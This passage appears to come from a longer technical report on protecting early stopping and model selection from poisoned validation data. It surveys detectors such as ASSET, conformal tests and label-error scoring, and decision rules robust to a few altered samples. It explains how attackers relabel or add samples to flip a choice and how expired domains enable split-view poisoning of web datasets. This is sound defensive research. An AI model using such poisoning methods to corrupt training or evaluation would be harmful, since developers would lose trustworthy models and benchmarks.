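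The developers then repeat the stopping or selection decision on the cleaned set. The main difficulty is choosing the score, because each kind of manipulation shows up in only some scores.

### Distance from trusted data

A sample may be suspicious because it lies far from everything in the trusted reference set. As in two-sample tests, the outputs of a late layer of a trained network usually give a better measure of distance than raw pixels. Another option is to train an autoencoder on the trusted samples and use its reconstruction error, which tends to be high for inputs unlike those it has learned to rebuild. Either score would probably pick out images as strange as MOSHI's. (A smooth generated image can also be unusually easy to rebuild, so very low errors deserve a look too.)

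Neither score can reveal a false label on a real photograph unless the defender measures the distance only to trusted samples with the same label. A photograph of a wolf labelled "dog" should then be far from the trusted photographs of dogs.

In *ASSET*, which presents a detector of the same name, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested seven older detectors on CIFAR-10 training sets containing backdoors. Three of them look for samples that stand out in a network's internal features. Averaged across attacks, each found between 52% and 70% of the poisoned images, but the rates varied widely. Spectral, one of the three, found 99.8% of the poisoned images from one attack and none from two others.

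Those features came from networks that had learned the attacker's pattern by training on the poisoned images. In validation poisoning, the candidate models are never trained on the manipulated samples, so their features may be less effective at separating those samples from clean ones.

### Disagreement between label and model

A model that has learned to recognise wolves will assign a low probability to the label "dog" on a photograph of a wolf. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used this idea to find honest mistakes in ten well-known datasets. They scored each sample by its margin:

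margin = probability of the given label − highest probability of any other label

If the model gives the wolf a 95% chance of being a wolf and a 3% chance of being a dog, the label "dog" has a margin of −0.92. The number of samples to flag was set using confident learning, which estimates how often samples of each true class carry each label, and from that the total number of errors. That many samples were flagged, starting with the lowest margins.

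The estimate assumes the chance of an error depends only on the true class. An attacker who chooses particular photographs breaks this assumption, so the number of samples flagged could be wrong even if the ranking is good. The probabilities must also come from a model that hasn't trained on the samples it scores. A model trained only on the training set meets this requirement for validation data, unless the two sets share samples.

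If a defender scores validation samples with one of the candidate models and deletes those whose labels differ from its predictions, the defender also removes the model's mistakes, which makes it look better than the other candidates. Deleting every such sample would raise its accuracy to 100%. It is safer to take the scores from a model that isn't a candidate, and to let people decide which labels are wrong.

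Inspecting labels doesn't help against an attacker who adds real, correctly labelled photographs that later checkpoints get wrong. The model's predictions will differ from those labels, but a reviewer will see that the labels are right and keep the samples.

### How the loss changes across checkpoints

The loss on a manipulated sample has to change at the right time to affect early stopping. A defender can therefore record every sample's loss after each epoch and rank the samples by how much their loss rose during the final patience window. If training may have run too long, the defender can instead rank them by how much their loss fell after most of the set had stopped improving. For 10,000 samples and 200 epochs, the record contains only two million numbers.

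Detectors for training data also use the loss, but in a different way. One of them, ABL, assumes that backdoored samples reach a very low loss early in training because the network learns the attacker's pattern quickly. In tests by Pan and colleagues, it found 60% of poisoned images on average. A low early loss is of little use for finding manipulated validation samples, because the model doesn't train on them.

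A rising loss is not enough reason to remove a sample, because the loss also rises on genuine samples that a network gets confidently wrong. If the defender removed every sample whose loss rises, the average loss on the rest could never rise. Early stopping would then lose its main signal and training would run longer, which is also what an attacker might try to cause.

### Removing samples and repeating the decision

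A more direct approach is to find which samples the decision depends on. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a way to do this for economics studies by looking for the smallest group of data points whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated average effect on household profit was positive or negative. Some results in other studies held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

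There are more than a billion ways to drop four points out of 400, and checking them all at one second each would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate how much the result would change if each point had slightly less weight. They use these estimates to pick the group with the largest combined effect, then rerun the full analysis without it. A reversed conclusion shows that removing this group is enough to change the result, but if the conclusion holds, some other group might still reverse it.

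The defender can find the exact smallest group of samples whose removal would change the choice between two models compared by average loss. Let dᵢ be model 1's loss on sample i minus model 2's loss on it. Model 2 wins if the sum of all the dᵢ is positive. In that case, the defender finds the smallest group by removing samples in order, from the largest dᵢ down, until the sum turns negative and model 1 wins.

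Suppose model 1's loss is lower than model 2's by an average of 0.02 on 990 genuine samples, but higher by 2.5 on each of ten manipulated ones. The differences sum to −19.8 + 25 = 5.2, so model 2 wins. Removing one manipulated sample lowers the sum to 2.7, and model 2 still wins, so a defender who tests samples one at a time would find no problem. Removing three lowers the sum to −2.3, and model 1 wins.

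The same method works for early stopping, except that the defender compares two epochs instead of two models. For each epoch in the patience window, the defender finds the smallest set of samples whose removal would have made that epoch a new best. This can show that training should have continued, but not when it would have stopped. If the manipulated samples triggered a cut in the learning rate, all the losses recorded afterwards depend on that cut, so the developers have to retrain from that point.

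A decision can depend on a few samples even when nobody has attacked the data. Suppose all 1,000 samples are genuine and the differences in loss follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same guess as before. If model 2 leads by 0.005, removing about six samples would reverse the result, not many more than the three in the attacked example. Broderick and colleagues found that this sensitivity arises whenever the effect is small compared with the noise in the data, even without gross outliers. They advise against discarding fragile results.

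The size of each difference may be a better clue. In that bell curve, the largest of 1,000 differences would be around 1, whereas each manipulated sample in the example has a difference of 2.5. Real differences in loss probably include more extreme values than a bell curve would predict, so the samples at the top of the list still need inspection.

Some public rankings of language models are just as fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to votes like those on Chatbot Arena in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Dropping 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model, which they confirmed by recomputing the ranking. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer, so developers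 could run a similar check before accepting a close result.

### ASSET: pushing the two groups apart

Most detectors rely on manipulated samples behaving differently from genuine ones, but ASSET trains a network to produce that difference. It needs a small base set of clean samples, which can come from the defender's trusted reference set. In most of their experiments, Pan and colleagues used a base set of 1,000 unlabeled images. They assume that the base set comes from the same source as the genuine samples and that the attacker controls no more than half of the suspect set.

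Training alternates between lowering a loss on the base set and raising a loss on the suspect set. Genuine samples in the suspect set resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Manipulated samples are affected mainly by the second step and end up with a high loss.

The loss in the first step is the variance of the network's raw outputs across the classes. It requires no labels and is low when the network favours no class. The second step raises the same loss, or the cross-entropy loss if the suspect set has labels.

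If only a few samples are manipulated, the second step acts almost entirely on genuine ones, and the separation fails. ASSET therefore uses another, much smaller network to choose the most suspicious samples in each batch, and applies the second step only to those. This network takes the outputs of a model trained on the poisoned data and learns to output 0 for samples from the base set and 1 for samples from the suspect set. A genuine sample could have come from either set, so its score stays between 0 and 1, while a manipulated sample can score close to 1. With 5% of the images poisoned by a simple backdoor, this selection raised the detection rate from 39.0% to 99.5%.

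To set the final threshold, ASSET sets aside the half of the samples with the highest loss and fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest. It then flags every sample whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many samples are manipulated.

Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET detected an average of 95.8% of the manipulated images, with an average false-alarm rate of 1.49%. Its worst results on both measures, 90.7% and 8.09%, came from the same attack. The hardest attack for the older detectors added faint noise to only 25 of 50,000 images and left their labels correct. None of the seven older detectors found more than 12% of those images, while ASSET found 92% with a false-alarm rate of 0.34%. ASSET also worked well on STL-10, another image collection, and on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

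The base set can be very small, but it has to be clean. With only ten images, ASSET still found 98.2% of the images poisoned by the simple backdoor. When Pan and colleagues put one poisoned image among the 1,000 in the base set, detection fell from 99.5% to 85.4%, and with ten poisoned images it fell to 0.16%. When they used traffic signs as the base set for CIFAR-10, ASSET flagged all the clean images and none of the poisoned ones. An attacker who knew the detector's full design and data could also reduce the detection rate, in one case to 36%.

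Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist in principle if poisoned samples never occur naturally. This condition is plausible for generated images and for photographs with an added pattern. It is false for a genuine photograph with a swapped label if the detector uses only the image, as ASSET's smaller network does. Nothing in the image would lead that network to select the wolf labelled "dog", although ASSET's cross-entropy step does use the label.

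There are two other obstacles to using ASSET on validation data. Its smaller network relies on a model that has already learned from the poisoned samples, and no such model exists in validation poisoning. The defender could train one on the validation set, but that set may hold 1,000 samples, compared with 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It is unknown how much these differences would reduce the detection rate.

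### Conformal detection and its guarantee

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which makes a classifier give a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer.

The defender first chooses a nonconformity score, which measures how strange an input looks with a given label. For a new input, the method tries every label in turn and calculates a p-value:

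p-value of a label = share of samples, including the new one, that look at least as strange

The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a threshold ε. If ε is 0.05, the set includes the correct label at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data.

This guarantee requires the samples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same samples is equally likely. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since each card dealt changes which cards remain. Emails collected over several years are usually not exchangeable, because the later ones differ from the earlier ones.

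To detect poisoning, Esfandiari and colleagues train one model on a dataset known to be clean and another on a suspect version of it. They then give both models the same input and flag it if the models' prediction sets have no label in common. Suppose an attacker has put a small magenta patch on some training images and labelled them "airliner". For a photograph of a military jet with the patch, the clean model's set might contain only "military jet" and the poisoned model's set only "airliner", so the test would flag the photograph.

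The guarantee on missed detections depends largely on the definition of an effective attack. An attack is effective on an input if the clean model's set excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model's set contains only that label. The two sets then cannot overlap, so the test can miss only inputs on which the attack did not meet this definition.

They also show that an empty overlap is rare when neither dataset is poisoned, with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. The proof assumes that the two datasets are independent, which is false for two versions of the same dataset. Without independence, the bound rises only to 10%, because each set misses the correct label at most 5% of the time.

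The experiments used image patches as the attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic sign images. The table gives the results for ε = 0.05 on images that neither model had trained on, half of which contained the patch.

| Dataset | Training images poisoned | Attack success | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
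| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test misses many images when the attack is weak, as the theory predicts. Esfandiari and colleagues also tried it on Witches' Brew, an attack that makes tiny changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With a threshold of 0.15, the test had a missed-detection rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

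They acknowledge that the method covers only classification and always needs some clean data, though they don't know how much. They also acknowledge that their definition of an attack doesn't directly cover attackers who add samples instead of altering existing ones, and that they haven't ruled out poisoned samples that individually follow the same distribution as clean ones.

The test's main problem for validation data is that, like ASSET, it needs a model trained on the poisoned samples. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who changes only validation data.

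A simpler test using the same p-values would still work. The defender calculates the p-value of each validation sample's given label by comparing the sample with the trusted reference set, and flags the sample if the p-value is at most ε. If genuine samples are exchangeable with the reference set, at most a fraction ε of them are flagged on average. The defender needs at least 99 trusted samples for ε = 0.01, because the smallest possible p-value with m trusted samples is 1/(m + 1). Unlike the guarantee for training data, this false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit how many manipulated samples the defender misses.

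### Why most flagged samples are genuine

Suppose a validation set of 10,000 samples contains 100 manipulated ones, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 manipulated samples and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Of the 585 flagged samples, only 15% are manipulated.

Catching all 100 manipulated samples would raise their share of the flagged samples to 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%, because there are 99 genuine samples for every manipulated one. A detector with ASSET's average rates on CIFAR-10 would flag about 243 samples, 39% of them manipulated.

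Accidental label errors make manipulated samples harder to find. Northcutt and colleagues had five online workers check each flagged sample, and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets. The table shows five of the datasets in which workers checked every flagged sample.

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of flags confirmed | Share of set confirmed wrong |
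|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| AudioSet | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

A score based on disagreement between label and model will flag honest errors as readily as malicious ones. If 5.83% of the 9,900 genuine samples were mislabelled, as in ImageNet, 577 would be honest errors. A detector that catches 90% of all false labels and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones would flag about 1,075 samples, and only 8% of them would be the attacker's.

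The real error rate may be even higher. Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review ImageNet images that confident learning had not flagged, and the experts judged 16% of the labels wrong. In most of these cases, more than one label fitted the image. Adding such cases raises the estimate for the whole ImageNet validation set to nearly 20%. A defender should therefore also inspect some unflagged samples at random to estimate how many the detector missed.

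The experts spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for the online workers. At the experts' pace, one reviewer would need about 11 hours to check 585 flagged samples. Most teams could manage that, but checking all 10,000 samples would take 186 hours.

### Why removing every odd sample is a mistake

Deleting all 585 flagged samples would be quicker. It would leave only ten manipulated samples, about 0.1% of the remaining set, but would also delete 5% of the genuine ones. That loss would hardly matter if the deleted genuine samples were a random selection.

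The clean samples that detectors flag by mistake are not random, because detectors flag what is unusual. Northcutt and colleagues give several examples of correctly labelled images that confident learning flagged, including a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway through an aeroplane's cockpit window. A deployed model has to handle such images too, and if they are removed, the validation set can no longer show which checkpoint handles them best.

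Deleting the samples with the highest loss is especially likely to remove rare classes. Suppose a validation set of 1,000 animal photographs includes ten wolves, and the training set has so few wolves that most models misclassify them. All ten could easily be among the 50 photographs with the highest loss. If the defender deletes those 50, recognising wolves no longer improves a checkpoint's validation score.

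If an attacker has relabelled the wolves as dogs, restoring the correct labels is better than deleting the photographs, because deletion leaves the set with no wolves. Before inspecting the flagged samples, the defender can count them by class and by source. A cluster in one class could mean that an attacker targeted it, or that the class is rare and the models perform badly on it.

Correcting labels can be worthwhile even if nobody has attacked the validation set. When Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models, removing the label errors hardly changed the overall ranking. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first under the original labels fell to 29th under the corrected labels, and the model that ranked last rose to first. Larger models had apparently learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes.

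In a simulation that raised the share of mislabelled images from 2.9% to about 9%, the small network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. Reviewers therefore don't need to know whether a false label was deliberate before they correct it.

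## Choosing stopping and selection rules that a few samples cannot overturn

Cleaning a validation set works only if someone finds the manipulated samples. Developers can also choose a decision rule that limits how much a few samples can affect the result, even if nobody finds them. When they compare two models by accuracy, they can work out such a limit by simple counting.

### How many changed samples a choice withstands

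Suppose model A classifies 94.0% of 10,000 validation samples correctly and model B 93.4%, so A leads by 60 correct answers. A sample adds one to A's lead if only A gets it right, subtracts one if only B does, and otherwise adds nothing. Changing a sample can therefore move the lead by at most two, from plus one to minus one. It follows that

a lead of more than 2k correct answers withstands any k changed samples

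With its lead of 60, model A still wins if an attacker changes 29 samples. With 30, the attacker could at best produce a tie, and with 31, model B could win. The attacker can make B win by picking 31 samples that only A gets right and relabelling them with B's answers.

The rule also applies to attacks that have already happened, which matters because the defender sees the scores only after any attack. If A leads by 60 now, A would also have led before an attacker changed up to 29 samples, whichever samples they were. If the attacker added samples instead, each moves the lead by at most one, so the choice of A withstands up to 59 additions.

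By this rule, changing ten of 1,000 samples can overturn a lead of almost two percentage points, twice the limit calculated earlier. The earlier limit applied to the lead on the 990 samples the attacker left alone, while this one applies to the lead on all 1,000 samples before the attack. Replacing a sample that favoured A with one that favours B therefore reduces A's lead by two samples.

Developers can record how many changed samples each selection withstands: "A selected with 9,400 of 10,000 correct, runner-up B 9,340, withstands 29 changed samples." They need to compare the winner only with the runner-up, because every other candidate trails by more. In the SkillOpt experiment by Koh and colleagues, the winning Skill led by seven correct answers out of 100. The attacker had changed ten answers, more than the three that such a lead withstands.

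A developer who wants to allow for 50 changed samples needs a lead of more than 100 correct answers. If the lead is smaller, the developer can keep every candidate within 100 correct answers of the leader. The model that would have won on the unaltered set must be on this shortlist, and the developer can choose from it using the trusted reference set or the cost of running each model. If the developer takes the leader instead, its accuracy on the unaltered set is at most 2k/n below the best candidate's, or one percentage point in this example.

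A choice that withstands tampering can still be due to chance. If A and B differ in correctness on 600 of the 10,000 samples, A's lead has a standard deviation of about 24 across genuine validation sets, so a lead of 60 is fairly unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 samples and the same percentages, the lead is only six. That lead withstands two changed samples, but chance alone could easily produce it.

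The same count applies to two epochs of one run. If epoch 140 has 9,400 correct answers and the best of the next twenty epochs has 9,396, a single changed sample cannot overturn the lead of four. Neighbouring checkpoints are often this close, so a decision to stop will rarely have a large margin. The 2k/n limit still applies to the checkpoints that exist, but not to those the run never reached.

### Accuracy when the labels are noisy

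The count works for accuracy because every sample has equal weight, but some other metrics built from right and wrong answers weight samples unequally. Macro-F1 gives each class a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed samples and false alarms, then averages the scores. If one of ten classes has only ten samples among 1,000, relabelling those ten can lower a perfect model's macro-F1 by ten percentage points or slightly more, while lowering its accuracy by one point.

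Theory also supports using accuracy when labels contain random errors. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that a perfect classifier has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels too. The proof assumes that such a classifier is possible, that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, and that the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one. With two classes and 25% of labels flipped, the maximum expected accuracy is 75%, and a model that scores 73% has a true error rate of at most 4%.

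The proof doesn't guarantee that two imperfect models keep their order. Chen and colleagues also calculate that, with 99% probability, a model's accuracy measured on 1,000 noisy samples overstates its expected accuracy on noisy labels by at most 4.8 percentage points. They conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable, but good candidates often differ by less than 4.8 points. The figure also applies to a model fixed in advance, not to one chosen as the best of 180.

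Their experiments are more encouraging than that bound. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 5,000 noisy validation samples reached 90.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.2% for the last checkpoint. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, selecting the checkpoint on 14,000 noisy samples gave 69.1% accuracy, and selecting it on clean samples gave 69.0%.

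Validation accuracy also selected checkpoints fairly well on medical images until most of the labels were wrong. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared the checkpoint chosen by noisy validation accuracy with the best checkpoint of the run. The table shows test accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, for networks trained with cross-entropy. In the last two rows, the chance of a label error depended on the image.

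| Label errors | Best checkpoint | Chosen on noisy validation set | Average of last few epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, random | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| 90%, random | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 50%, depending on the image | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| 90%, depending on the image | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The training method also mattered. With T-Revision, which estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, the chosen checkpoint was 11 percentage points below the best at 50% image-dependent noise.

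None of this protects against an attacker who picks the samples. A few false labels concentrated in one class are enough to violate the theorem's assumptions, as in the earlier example of ten wolves relabelled as dogs.

### Limiting the loss on each sample

Capping each sample's loss at some value B makes cross-entropy safer. Changing one sample then moves the total difference between two models by at most 2B, so a total lead of more than 2kB withstands k changed samples. For example, a lead of 0.02 in average loss over 1,000 samples is a total lead of 20, which withstands three changed samples if the cap is 3.

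A lower cap gives more protection but may hide real progress. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3 on every sample, so with a cap of 2 its score would be stuck at 2 when training begins, and early stopping might end the run before the score could improve. For 1,000 classes the cap has to be above 6.9, and the same lead then withstands only one changed sample. A cap also hides any improvement on samples that the model still gets badly wrong, which may include most of a rare class.

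C-Loss has a limit built in. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, the version that Apicella and colleagues used is

C-Loss = 1 − exp(−2 × error²)

where the error is the difference between the label and the model's output. Errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 give losses of 0.39, 0.86 and almost exactly 1. If a model grows more confident that a false label is wrong and the error rises from 1 to 2, the loss rises by only 0.14. Ten manipulated samples in 1,000 can hide a fall of at most about 0.01 in the C-Loss on the genuine samples.

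Apicella and colleagues measured how much using such a score hurts performance when there is no attack. For the tabular data, they used networks with one hidden layer and between 0.3 and 50 weights per training sample. For the two image collections, they trained ResNet-50, a standard deep network, from scratch. They trained every network for the full number of epochs, recorded all the scores, and worked out afterwards where early stopping would have ended, so the comparison used the same run for both methods.

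The table shows the shortfall in test performance as a share of the best checkpoint's performance. One run in twenty had a larger shortfall than the figure shown. All the networks were trained with cross-entropy. In each cell, the first figure is for choosing a checkpoint after the full run and the second is for early stopping.

| Data and metric | Validation cross-entropy | Validation C-Loss | Metric itself |
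|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, accuracy | 12.5% / 17.1% | 19.3% / 16.3% | 10.4% / 19.8% |
| Tables, macro-F1 | 31.2% / 33.5% | 21.8% / 38.7% | 17.1% / 43.4% |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% / 18.3% | 1.6% / 1.6% | 1.8% / 3.0% |
| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% / 21.0% | 1.4% / 1.4% | 2.1% / 2.1% |

On images, C-Loss was far better than cross-entropy, so developers would benefit from switching to it even if they faced no attacker. On tabular data, the result depends on how they use C-Loss. With early stopping and macro-F1, its shortfall was about five percentage points larger than cross-entropy's.

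Apicella and colleagues conclude that no score is best in every setting. They tested only one patience value and included no transformers, the networks behind current language models. They also did not vary the size of the validation set separately. That size matters a lot because it determines how many samples an attacker has to control.

### Trimming and grouping the losses

Developers who want to keep ordinary cross-entropy can average it with a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest values. When comparing two models, they should calculate each sample's difference in loss and trim those differences, because trimming each model's losses separately would compare averages over different samples.

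In the example from the previous section, ten manipulated samples outweigh model 1's average lead of 0.02 on the 990 genuine ones, so model 2 wins on the ordinary average. Trimming ten differences from each end removes all the manipulated samples and ten genuine ones that strongly favour model 1. If the genuine differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, model 1 still leads by about 0.012 and wins. Making the manipulated samples more extreme wouldn't help the attacker, but if there were 20 of them, ten would remain after trimming and model 2 would win.

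The drawback of trimming is that it discards the samples on which the models differ most. If model 1 is better mainly because it recognises wolves, trimming may remove the ten wolves in the set.

To compute the median of means, the developers divide the samples at random into groups, average the differences within each group and take the median of those averages. Ten manipulated samples can affect at most ten groups, so with 21 groups most are clean and the median must stay within the range of the clean averages.

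But that range can be wide. With 1,000 samples, each of the 21 groups has about 48 samples, and the clean averages have a standard deviation of 0.043 around model 1's lead of 0.02. If the attacker pushes ten groups far in model 2's favour, the median becomes the average of the clean group most favourable to model 2. That group gives model 2 a lead of about 0.05 on average, so the attack succeeds. With 100 groups of ten samples, model 1 would keep a lead of about 0.007 on average, which is small enough for chance to reverse. These calculations assume a bell curve, and real loss differences are probably more uneven.

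### Longer patience or a fixed number of epochs

Longer patience makes a false plateau harder to create, but it takes more computing time. Raising the patience from 5 to 20 adds at least 15 epochs to every run that stops early, or 2,700 for a grid of 180 models.

The protection weakens as training slows. If the genuine loss falls by only 0.0005 per epoch, ten manipulated samples in 1,000 can hide 20 epochs of progress by raising their losses by 0.99 each. Longer patience also helps an attacker who wants to prolong training, because a single new low in validation loss then extends training by 20 epochs instead of five.

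Developers can avoid the stopping problem by training for a fixed number of epochs and scoring the saved checkpoints afterwards. Apicella and colleagues point out that this is the same as setting the patience to the length of the run. If developers also fix the learning-rate schedule in advance, the validation data cannot affect training. In the table of shortfalls above, choosing a checkpoint after a full run did at least as well as early stopping in all but one case.

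The disadvantages are the extra epochs of training and the storage needed for the checkpoints. The attacker can still influence which checkpoint is selected, so developers should combine this method with a score that limits each sample's influence. They should also avoid setting the number of epochs based on earlier runs scored on the same poisoned validation set, because the attacker can influence that number too.

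### Using more than one validation set

Cross-validation gives little protection against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data. Every sample counts once in the averaged score, so an attacker who controls 1% of the data still has 1% of the weight, and the manipulated samples now enter the training data as well. Cross-validation helps more against an attacker who can change only a fixed number of samples, because the score covers the whole dataset. Ten manipulated samples are 1% of a validation set of 1,000 but only 0.1% of a full dataset of 10,000.

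*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* also notes that retraining on every split takes a lot of computation, and uses a small trusted validation set instead. When an attacker added more poisoned samples to the training set, selection on the trusted set automatically led to stronger regularisation. Settings fixed in advance did worse, because weak regularisation left the model vulnerable and strong regularisation reduced its accuracy when there was no attack. These results show the value of clean validation data, but not whether a selection rule would work on poisoned validation data.

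Another option is to collect several validation sets from separate sources and require them to agree. For early stopping, what the attacker can do with one set depends on the rule:

- If training stops as soon as any set shows a plateau, the attacker can end it early but cannot prolong it.
- If it stops only when all sets show a plateau, the attacker can prolong it but cannot end it early.
- If it stops when two of three sets show a plateau, the attacker needs one of the honest sets to go along by chance.

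Small honest sets fairly often pick the worse model by chance, which can give an attacker's set a majority. Suppose the developers split 1,000 samples into three sets and take a majority vote between two models whose true difference in loss is 0.02, with the same standard deviation of 0.3 as before. Each honest set picks the better model 89% of the time, and the majority of three honest sets picks it 97% of the time. If an attacker controls one set, both of the others have to be right, which happens 79% of the time. This is still a large improvement over using only one set, where an attacker who controlled it would have full control of the choice.

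The sets must be independent, because three sets labelled by the same annotators or copied from the same website can all contain the same manipulated samples. Clean sets can also disagree if they contain different kinds of input, in which case the poisoned set determines the outcome.

### Removing bad candidates before the comparison

The most damage an attack on model selection can do is to get the worst candidate chosen, as Petrucci and colleagues' results showed. Developers can therefore limit the damage by dropping bad candidates before they look at any validation scores. For example, they can measure each model's processing time on typical inputs, without labels. If every model left on the list takes at most twice as long as the fastest, an attack on the selection can at most double the processing time.

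Training loss can reveal models that have learned nothing. If the MNIST network selected under the MOSHI attack was one of these, as suggested earlier, checking the training log would have ruled it out. Even a small trusted reference set can identify plainly bad models. With 100 trusted samples, the difference between 90% and 60% accuracy is about five times its standard error.

The limits should be generous, because a strict time limit might remove the most accurate model, and a model that improves slowly at first might look too poor to keep after a few epochs. Screening also cannot protect the choice between two decent models, but a wrong choice there does little damage because the models differ little in quality.

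### Stopping without validation data

Some methods decide when to stop by monitoring the model's own predictions. The best tested is Label Wave, from *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025). After each epoch, it counts the training samples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. The count falls while the model learns simple patterns, then rises when the model starts to fit wrongly labelled samples, because this also makes its predictions on other samples unstable. Label Wave averages the count over several epochs and keeps the checkpoint at the first low point, with a patience setting to ignore brief rises.

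On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, networks stopped by Label Wave reached 81.6% test accuracy. Holding out 5% of the data for validation gave 80.3%, and holding out 30% gave 77.4%. Part of Label Wave's advantage comes from training on all the data. Yuan and colleagues also tried different networks, optimisers and kinds of label errors. In their main comparison, the checkpoint Label Wave selected was always within one percentage point of the best.

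The Label Wave paper acknowledges that the method doesn't work when the training labels have very few errors or none, because the count may never start to rise. This is a serious problem here because pure validation poisoning leaves the training set untouched. If that set is also well labelled, Label Wave may find no stopping point.

An older method, from *Rethinking Neural Networks With Benford's Law* (Sahu, Java and colleagues, 2021), uses the leading digits of a network's weights to decide when to stop training. It measures how closely they follow Benford's law, which describes many collections of real-world numbers, such as the populations of countries. Under this law, a leading digit d occurs with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. In 100 runs of a small network on CIFAR-10, the method gave an average test accuracy of 59.0%,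 compared with 58.0% for stopping with the best size of validation set.

The method is mainly of historical interest. Nobody knows why the digits contain information about accuracy. The signal also has a very narrow range, since even an untrained network can have a correlation of more than 0.99 with Benford's law. With DenseNet-121, a larger network that did not clearly overfit, the signal rose and fell periodically, so it gave no obvious place to stop.

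Both methods make developers rely on the training set instead of the validation set, because the predictions and weights they use come from training. That helps if the training data are better protected, but someone who can alter those data might be able to shift the stopping point as well as the weights. Neither method was designed to choose between architectures or learning rates, so a developer with 180 candidates still needs some validation data.

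### Which rules have faced an attack

Most of these rules have been tested only on ordinary data or random label errors, if at all. The 2k margin follows from counting and needs no experiment, but it is not known how often real selections have a useful margin.

| Rule | Ordinary data or random label errors | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | Tested by Apicella and colleagues | Failed in most of the attacks by Petrucci and colleagues |
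| Highest share of correct answers | Tested by Chen and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and others | Failed in the SkillOpt experiment, where the attacker also poisoned training questions |
| C-Loss | Tested on ordinary data | Not tested |
| Selection on a trusted validation set | Tested on ordinary data | Helped against poisoned training data |
| Label Wave | Tested on random and real label errors | Not tested |
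| Benford's law | Tested on ordinary data | Not tested |
| Trimmed mean, median of means, agreement between sets, screening of candidates | Only calculated here | Not tested |

A fair test would use an attacker who knows the rule. If the loss is capped, for example, extreme samples are a waste of effort, and a sensible attacker would look for inputs on which the candidates disagree just enough to move the score. MOSHI's samples were made to exploit an uncapped average, so a rule that withstands them might still fail against samples designed to exploit that rule.

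## Guarding the data, watching the run and responding to an alarm

A robust decision rule limits the harm a few manipulated samples can do, but any rule fails once the attacker controls enough of the validation set. Developers can keep the attacker's share small by controlling where the data come from and who can change them. During training, they can compare the validation loss with the loss on a trusted reference set, and use that set to correct the decision if the two disagree. No published experiment seems to have tested this routine against validation poisoning, so the thresholds and sample sizes below are derived, and the experiments described are of attacks on training.

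### How a stranger can alter a public dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that tampering with public data can be cheap. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. This is called split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who later download the images see different data.

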